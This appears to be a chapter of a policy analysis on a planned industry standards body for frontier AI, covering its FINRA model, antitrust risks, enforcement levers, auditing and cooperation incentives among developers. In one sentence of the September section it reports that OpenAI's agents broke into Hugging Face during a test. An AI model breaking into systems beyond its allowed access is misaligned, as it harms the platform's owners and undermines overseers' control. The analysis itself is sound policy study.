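By the end of 2025 twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks. Each chose its own thresholds and tests and largely judged its own compliance. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a self-regulatory body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), through which members would set their own common standards for testing and auditing. The heads of all three companies had earlier asked for something stronger, backed by government.

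### From the Frontier Model Forum to the G7

The three companies already had a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in July 2023. It supports safety research and publishes recommended practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum does not test its members' models or punish members that ignore its recommendations.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wanted a body with more authority. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he spent months quietly briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met the heads of AI companies in Evian, France. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Hassabis asking at the meeting for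 "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to AI labs.

The US government had meanwhile begun restricting AI models case by case. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the Anthropic episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

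Hassabis published a full proposal for a standards body, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Industry would provide most of the money, and the federal government would oversee the body. A model would count as "frontier" if it scored above set levels on the body's benchmarks, and its developer would submit it for testing up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

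A 30-day review could last longer than the freeze on Anthropic's models did, but a developer could plan for it. The proposal therefore suited the large developers for the same reason a firm facing a harsh, uncertain law may prefer a mild, certain one.

Rivals welcomed the plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the plan's supporters, and Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture nine months earlier, thought it was better than direct government regulation.

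But the three chief executives wanted different things, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Altman wanted a US-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries and make access to frontier models and markets depend on compliance. Hassabis's body was the easiest for a government to accept, because it needed little public money and no licensing law at the start.

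### The order that stalled

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to create the body itself. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would supervise the new body. Kahn explains the choice of a financial regulator by noting that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them.

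Officials drafted an executive order, but Donald Trump did not sign it. He did sign an order on AI innovation and security at the start of June, but that was a separate measure. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

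These explanations are compatible, since executives with access to the president can strengthen the doubters on the president's staff. Meta and Nvidia also had commercial reasons to object, though these do not show that their objections were insincere. Meta has released open-weight models, which a testing rule could restrict, and Nvidia sells chips to the developers that a slowdown would hold back.

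According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had asked for supervision, to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", so the developers had little reason to expect a strict federal law if they failed to agree. DuPont had faced nearly the opposite situation in 1986, when officials were threatening deeper cuts than the company wanted.

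Pressure from inside the companies was stronger. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement asking the government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

### September 2026

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. One reason was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach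 an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a joint body before the essay appeared, and Gold traces the talks to Hassabis's July proposal. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

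Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The body's main task would be to turn developers' existing promises into specific practices. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and decide who was qualified to audit a model or a laboratory. The reports described no power to punish a company that refused to comply.

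The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests some, but several members doubted it had the resources for the job. CAISI had also struggled to keep a director. The administration replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor resigned after about three months. An independent tester would also have trouble finding staff without ties to AI companies, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

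The people under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration; and Arati Prabhakar, who had advised the Biden administration. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The working group had not yet contacted some of them, so the list mostly shows that the companies wanted people whom both political parties and safety researchers would trust.

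SAFA's first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and most open-weight developers. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models it assesses, so these developers could come under its standards later if their models scored highly enough. The companies had not decided who could join.

### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

Hassabis took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. FINRA's members fund this work through fees.

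The law requires nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor like the SEC.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
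| Duty to take part | Legal duty for brokers | Voluntary, then a condition of entering the US market | No legal duty |
| Board | More public members than industry ones | Majority independent, with open-source seats | Not settled |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion from the business | Exclusion from the US market | None reported |

Compulsory membership raises *p*, the penalty for skipping the standard in the first section's two-firm market. A broker that leaves FINRA loses all its income from the public. A developer that left SAFA would lose some reputation and perhaps some staff, and it could point to Meta as a large competitor that had never been assessed.

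FINRA has not been a strict regulator, even with its powers. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who thinks some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. After FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm, SLCG, found at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may be quicker than others to see misconduct. But a body with weaker powers and the same source of funding is unlikely to be tougher than FINRA.

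Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it. Karpf adds that evaluators paid much less than the engineers beside them would soon apply for the engineers' jobs, and evaluators paid as much would depend on the industry's money. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

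METR's reviews of Anthropic are some evidence against this, since METR published harsh criticism of the company after receiving access from it. But Anthropic could have refused that access. The nuclear industry's inspection institute is a better precedent for what a joint body can achieve, but it had the backing of a federal regulator, which SAFA would lack.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest ways to make a joint body more independent:

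- No AI company's money should pay for writing the standards. Companies could pay for shared testing tools instead.
- Established public-interest institutions should carry out the evaluations.
- Companies should promise money and access to their models together, for several years, including access to models they use only internally. They could then not quietly withdraw one or the other.

They also warn that tests of frontier models are still immature, so early results deserve only provisional confidence. A body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

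The last of their three suggestions would do the most to strengthen a voluntary body. A company that signed such an agreement could still leave, but only by publicly breaking a contract. The companies could adopt this suggestion without help from the federal government.

Brookings wants outside enforcement and cites the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent. The G7 set up the task force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. These standards are not treaties, but financial markets shun countries on the task force's blacklist. For similar enforcement in AI, buyers or governments would have to refuse models that SAFA had not approved. In September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, but they did not promise to use SAFA's results, and allied governments may hesitate to rely on a body that American companies run.

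### Three companies as one champion

Each of the three companies has some claim to be the champion. Google DeepMind designed the institution and did the early lobbying. Hassabis was an easier messenger than Altman or Amodei, whom Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) describes as carrying baggage. But the proposal did not commit Google to anything before its rivals. Anthropic did commit first, on embedded evaluators, so it fits the definition of a champion firm more closely. OpenAI had published a blueprint for federal regulation in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), and its security failure gave the talks much of their urgency.

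Firms can adopt first more easily if they act together. In the two-firm market, a lone adopter ended up 2 worse off. Suppose instead that the industry has several firms and three of them adopt at once. Each of the three gains 2 from every adoption, or 6 in total. It also pays 3 to comply and loses 1 in business to firms that haven't adopted, so it is 2 better off even if no other firm joins.

Any of the three would do better still by quitting while the others carried on, since it would gain 4 from their efforts and lose nothing. The other two would then each gain 4 and lose 4, so they would have no reason to continue. If they stopped, the quitter would also end up with 0. The group can therefore hold together only if its members notice when one of them cheats, so the work on incident reports and auditors may matter more to SAFA's survival than any particular safety rule.

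The closest earlier case is the council that five card networks set up to own Visa's security standard. But those networks wrote rules for merchants, whom they could stop from taking cards, while AI developers would write rules for themselves.

Unlike DuPont or Apple, a joint champion needs its members to agree. Apple could choose a 398-day limit for web certificates without asking anyone, but three founders with equal standing can adopt only what the least willing of them will accept. A company that is behind in the race has more to lose from a long review than one that is ahead. But a joint standard is harder for outsiders to dismiss as one company's scheme to raise its rivals' costs, though they can accuse the founders of acting as a cartel.

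### The antitrust dispute

On 18 September, three days after OpenAI confirmed the talks, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

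American antitrust law treats a secret deal to limit output very differently from a shared test method. Courts usually weigh a safety standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and the boiler and conduit cases show how a company can lose by manipulating the standard-setting process. An agreement to develop new models more slowly looks more like a limit on output. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several executives publicly praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. Regular private meetings could give future plaintiffs stronger evidence.

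Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, because some safety work carries more legal risk than the rest. Under existing law, companies can probably agree on how to report incidents or qualify auditors. A shared limit on the pace of AI development is riskier, and Amodei acknowledges in his essay that some forms of coordination on pacing are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Hassabis's July proposal also included a coordinated slowdown, but under federal oversight.

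Without a government supervisor, the companies may therefore have lost legal protection as well as authority. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange keep fixed commission rates, which antitrust law would normally forbid, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. An AI body under the SEC might have claimed similar protection, though the securities laws don't mention AI models. Three competitors running a body by themselves cannot claim protection on that basis.

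The waiver has few supporters outside the industry. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

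The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its opinion does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers, from suing for three times their losses. A 2004 federal law gives some relief from triple damages to standards organisations with open, balanced and consensus-based procedures, but not to the companies that take part in them. SAFA might qualify if it were open to competitors and critics, but probably not if its three founders controlled it.

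### Smaller and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to "who writes them, who gets to participate". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article about Amodei's earlier call for government power to block releases, compares such rules to an approval process that brand-name drug companies design and that is too costly for generic drug makers.

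Hassabis's proposal answers part of this. It would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and give open-source developers seats on the board. He also told Axios that being tested would carry prestige. The exemption helps a start-up with a modest model, but it does much less for a small company with a very capable one, because it depends on the model's abilities and not, as in California's law, on the developer's revenue. If testing cost $20 million a model, testing one model would take a fifth of the annual revenue of a company that earned $100 million, but a negligible share of Google's.

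Open-weight developers would also find it harder to meet Hassabis's expectation that developers help fix critical flaws that appear after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw in a day, but one that has published the weights can only offer a corrected version and hope that people download it. Strict rules would therefore burden open-weight developers more, even if nobody intended that. The extra burden may be justified if open-weight models also pose a greater risk, but three companies that sell access to closed models are poorly placed to decide that alone.

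The exemption could also cover too much. Under the proposal, the body would regularly update the benchmarks that define a frontier model. If the threshold rises as the best models improve, a model that needed testing in 2026 could be exempt in 2028, even though its abilities are just as dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that open-source models could contain today's cyber capabilities, along with worse biological and nuclear threats, within 18 months. A fixed threshold for dangerous abilities, like those in the companies' own frameworks, would avoid this problem, but it would bring more small developers under the rules each year.

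Smaller companies have another forum. In June a committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a risk-management standard for frontier AI, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). This process answers Gomez's complaint about participation, but it is likely to be slower, and the standard will be voluntary unless a government or large customer requires it. SAFA's founders could submit their own tests and incident rules to the committee as a first draft, much as Visa's text became the industry's, and let their competitors vote on them.

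## Which levers a frontier AI developer has

The planned joint body would have no power over a developer that refused to join. To bring that developer under its standards, the founders would need the levers that earlier champions used: law, control of access, platform rules or public pledges. AI developers can use each of these to some extent, but none has the kind of power over its competitors that Visa had over merchants or Apple had over certificate issuers.

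### Law

A champion does best to back a law that it can already obey and that an inspector can check. Amodei proposes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to build the next one. An inspector can check how long the developer waited, but someone has to judge whether the model is much more powerful.

Security rules are a more promising start, because developers already want to stop thieves from copying their models. At the RAND Corporation, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, outlined a federal law of this kind. A new institute in the Commerce Department would register high-risk models, approve each developer's security plan and inspect its sites, and government teams would try to break into its systems. Penalties would escalate and could end in an order to suspend operations. The team compared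 this law with three gentler options:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Condition of selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with some government help | Low | Low | Low |

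These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues studied rules for chemical plants, nuclear power, health records and other fields, but found too little public data on security performance to conclude which regimes work best. The ratings also cover only security, and a developer could fully protect a model from theft and still sell the public a dangerous product. A security law would also require little of open-weight developers, because they publish their model weights.

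The electricity industry offers a precedent for giving a voluntary body legal force. In 1965 a blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. An industry council, now called NERC, then wrote voluntary reliability rules, which some utilities did not fully follow. NERC itself asked Congress for enforcement powers and got them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The founders of the AI body could make the same request, though NERC got its powers forty years after the 1965 blackout.

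Laws can also become less effective over time. Federal security rules for chemical plants became unenforceable in 2023, when the law authorizing them expired. The office that enforces health-data rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. A champion that wants rivals to stay bound has to keep lobbying for the regulator's budget after the law passes.

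### Cloud companies, chip makers and buyers

Many AI developers rent computing power to train their models and run them for customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do under money-laundering laws, and cut off those who break the rules. This is easiest for training, where a few large customers book long jobs. Once a model is in use, requests arrive in enormous numbers, many from other programs, and monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy.

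Cloud companies have little reason to volunteer to police AI developers, who are their customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so refusing to serve a rival could expose them to the same kind of antitrust claims as the steel companies that voted down plastic conduit. A law that put the same duty on every cloud company would address both problems, but the champion would first have to persuade a legislature to pass it.

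Chip makers are no more likely to help, since Nvidia's chief executive reportedly opposed even the federal version of the joint body. A reward might be easier to arrange than a ban. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, suggested early access to the newest computing hardware as an incentive for good conduct. Early access would matter little to Google, which designs its own chips.

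Large buyers can sometimes force a standard on their suppliers, as Walmart did. But Roberts and Ziosi argue in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that no buyer of AI can dictate terms this way, because companies in every sector use the same models and none of them buys enough. The federal government is one of the few customers large enough to try. It already authorises cloud services for its agencies through a programme called FedRAMP, which Mitch and colleagues propose extending to AI developers. This lever works only on companies that want federal business, and some may give that business up if the rules are too strict. FedRAMP has also struggled to keep up with applications, and some agencies have used uncertified services instead of waiting.

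### Insurers and the nuclear precedent

An insurer can refuse to cover a firm that ignores a safety code. But insurance can also make a firm careless, because the insurer will pay for accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance does more to enforce safety than to encourage carelessness, drawing heavily on nuclear power. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, though it did not fund the study.

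Before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear plants had liability insurance from an insurer that inspects its clients. From 1975 the operators also had to help pay for any very large accident at one another's plants. Neither arrangement led them to police each other, which they did only after the accident turned the public and regulators against the whole industry.

US nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and NEIL, an insurer owned by its policyholders. An operator has to belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. INPO otherwise relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once leaked damaging information to the federal regulator, which led to the firing of a plant owner's top two executives.

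An AI champion could try to copy this by working with the joint body's other founders to set up a mutual insurer that covers only developers that pass the body's assessments. If four members shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $500 million, so each would have good reason to monitor the others. But the mutual would have no influence over a rival that chose to go without cover.

Ordinary policies exclude many of the worst outcomes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. The biggest companies could also insure themselves through a subsidiary, which would do little to restrain its parent company. Trout therefore proposes a law requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover against specified catastrophes, either from an outside insurer or through a mutual they own. Trout expects commercial insurers to charge 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured for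 policies of a few hundred million dollars, and expects most to refuse anything much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, or the government could force insurers to share the risk.

Even at 10 percent of coverage a year, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million annually. That is 2 percent of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 40 percent for one earning $500 million. The mandate could greatly raise rivals' costs unless the required coverage rose with a company's size, as Trout suggests it could.

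A harder problem is that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base prices. Legal and policy scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones, because cyber insurers have struggled to make that distinction among their own clients. They also found that lawyers hired by cyber insurers helped clients bury damaging information, which reduces liability without making anyone safer. Trout replies that insurers can still require particular precautions and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale.

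This reply works better for common accidents than for rare catastrophes, where nobody yet knows which precautions are enough. Trout also rightly argues that AI developers need not wait for an accident like Three Mile Island before acting, although the nuclear operators acted only after that accident.

### Platform rules

Apple could shorten the lifetime of everyone's certificates because a website uses the same certificate in every browser. AI developers don't depend on each other in this way, since a chatbot can answer questions without a competitor's approval. Roberts and Ziosi point out that, except for open-source systems, there is little technical need for different companies' AI systems to work together.

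A developer can set rules for the businesses that build products on its model, and cut off those that break them. This is a little like Visa's power over merchants, except that businesses that use a model can switch to another one. The rules also don't bind the developer's competitors.

Google and Apple have more reach because they run app stores, where they could require AI apps to meet a safety standard. That requirement would not cover people who use a model through a website or businesses that connect to it directly. A stronger lever might appear if AI agents from different companies begin to interact routinely. A company whose agents everyone needed to reach could then block agents without a recognised safety certificate. No AI developer seems to be in that position yet.

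### What a pledge can show buyers

Customers can judge some kinds of AI safety. Public tests compare how often chatbots invent facts, and reviewers report on the quality of code that models write. Trout concludes that competition already pushes developers to fix faults like these because buyers notice them. A developer that promised fewer such errors could win business.

Buyers cannot see whether a developer has kept a pledge to prevent catastrophes, because a careless company that has been lucky has the same clean record as a careful one. Askell and colleagues add that buyers cannot safely wait to learn from failures if the first serious one might be irreversible. StarKist's pledge was easier to believe because observers on many of the boats counted dead dolphins.

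Vague conditions weaken a pledge further. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Askell and colleagues present this as a way to avoid a harmful race, but OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival's values were acceptable, so nobody outside the company could show that it had broken the promise.

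### Measuring safety

A browser can check a certificate's lifetime by subtracting one date from another. No such number exists for the safety of an AI model, so standard-setters have to choose what to check. They can require a result, such as keeping thieves out, and let each firm decide how to achieve it, as federal rules for chemical plants did. Or they can require a procedure, as the payment-card standard mostly does. A procedure is easier to check, but a company can follow it exactly and still cause harm.

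The catastrophes that a frontier AI standard is meant to prevent have not happened yet, so the standard will probably rely heavily on procedures, such as running certain tests and publishing a report. A developer could complete every test and still release a dangerous model because the tests missed the danger.

Better auditing would help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine a company's confidential records, staff and models, and rate how much confidence their findings deserve on a four-level scale. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at level 4 they could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2, as a near-term goal, for those closest to the leading edge.

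They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or software, and that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They propose letting findings expire when the facts behind them change, and adding continuous automated monitoring. Many of them work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but their frankness about what auditors can't yet do makes the proposal more credible.

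Traditional standards organisations are badly placed to keep up with model releases. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their test case, and report that the International Organization for Standardization takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard. A developer releasing a major model every four months would release four to nine in that time. Some companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the process.

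Roberts and Ziosi conclude that established standards bodies should write general management standards for "trailing-edge" problems that experts already understand, and leave "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test the newest models, to quicker groups like industry consortia and government AI institutes. They considered replacing the established bodies, as internet engineers did when they wrote their own standards, but decided against it because companies have a commercial reason to make networks connect and much less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. They also thought that rushing the established bodies would weaken the broad agreement that gives their standards authority.

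Fairness may be an unusually hard test case. People disagree about what it means, and one interviewee noted that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain. Governments might agree sooner that a model should not help anyone make a biological weapon, although they would still have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

The proposed division of labour also gives the quicker groups most of the power. If a management standard requires "appropriate testing", whoever writes the tests decides what the standard means, and for frontier AI that could easily be the developers. McDonnell & Miller similarly gained its advantage from the boiler code by answering questions about it. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that large technology companies already have too much influence in the traditional bodies, but those bodies at least have formal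 votes and national delegations.

### Rivals a few months behind

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and many of the strongest come from China. Anyone with suitable computers can run these models without a cloud company and so avoid the gatekeepers described above. Ansari cites arguments that capable open-weight models have made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete, and that restricting access to them without controls on hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Ansari's own view is that any scheme needs cloud companies but cannot rely on them alone.

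A law in one country has limited reach. The United States could forbid American companies to host or buy models that fail a standard, but this would not stop a Chinese developer from training one, or anyone else from downloading it. DuPont escaped a similar problem with CFCs by supporting a treaty, but a treaty on AI would be harder to enforce. Only a few large plants could make CFC substitutes, whereas a published model can be copied at almost no cost.

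A standard that binds only closed developers could still give defenders time. If open models trail closed ones by four months, the closed developers' safeguards keep a dangerous new ability out of general circulation for about that long. Defenders can use those months to repair the software flaws that the newest models can find, for instance. After that the benefit ends, but the developers that follow the standard still bear the burden of complying. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules could hand an advantage to foreign competitors, especially those in China. Developers may exaggerate this danger when they lobby against a rule, but it is hard to dismiss when the gap is this short.

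### The cost of waiting

Delay costs more when products age quickly. If a new model leads the market for four months before a competitor overtakes it, a six-week safety delay uses up about a third of that time. The same delay would take up about 1 percent of the sales life of a product that sells for ten years. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, while models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

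If every developer waited equally long, none would lose its place. Askell and colleagues examine when companies will trust each other enough to accept such a bargain. Let *t* be the chance, in one firm's estimate, that its rival will cooperate. The firm should cooperate if

*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b* > *t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *d*

The firm's payoff is *a* when both firms cooperate, *b* when only it does, *c* when only its rival does, and *d* when neither does. Cooperation becomes more attractive as *t*, *a* and *b* rise and as *c* and *d* fall.

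In the two-firm market, where *a* is 1, *b* is −2, *c* is 3 and *d* is 0, no value of *t* makes cooperation the better choice, so trust alone is not enough. If a lever cuts *c* to 0, so that a firm gains nothing by exploiting a careful rival, cooperation is better when *t* is above two thirds. If mutual carelessness also lowers each firm's payoff by 1, because an accident would hurt the whole industry, *t* only has to be above one half.

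Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make cooperation on safety more likely: correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals and risks, doing joint safety research, opening up to more outside scrutiny, and using rewards or penalties. The first three mostly build trust, and in this example they would fail without the fourth.

Cooperation is harder when rivals are close, since a small lapse by one can decide who leads. Rapid progress also weakens the threat of retaliation. In the two-firm market, that threat worked only if a firm valued next year's profit at least two thirds as much as this year's. Suppose a firm values it 90 percent as much, but there is some chance each year that one developer will pull so far ahead that the others can no longer punish it. Cooperation breaks down once that chance exceeds about 26 percent.

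The argument depends on an advantage to being first, but Askell and colleagues admit that companies entering a market later often do better, partly because they can learn from the leader's spending. They also treat cooperation as all or nothing, although a company can cut its safety work gradually, and rivals may not notice.

Their most doubtful assumption is that concerns other than profit almost always push developers towards caution. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it believed a world led by less careful developers would be more dangerous. Trout describes an idealistic founder who wrongly believes a powerful system is safe and releases it for humanity's benefit, ignoring outside warnings. If each developer had an independent 5 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be 23 percent with five developers and 40 percent with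 ten. Developers with good intentions would still need some way to check one another's judgement before a release.
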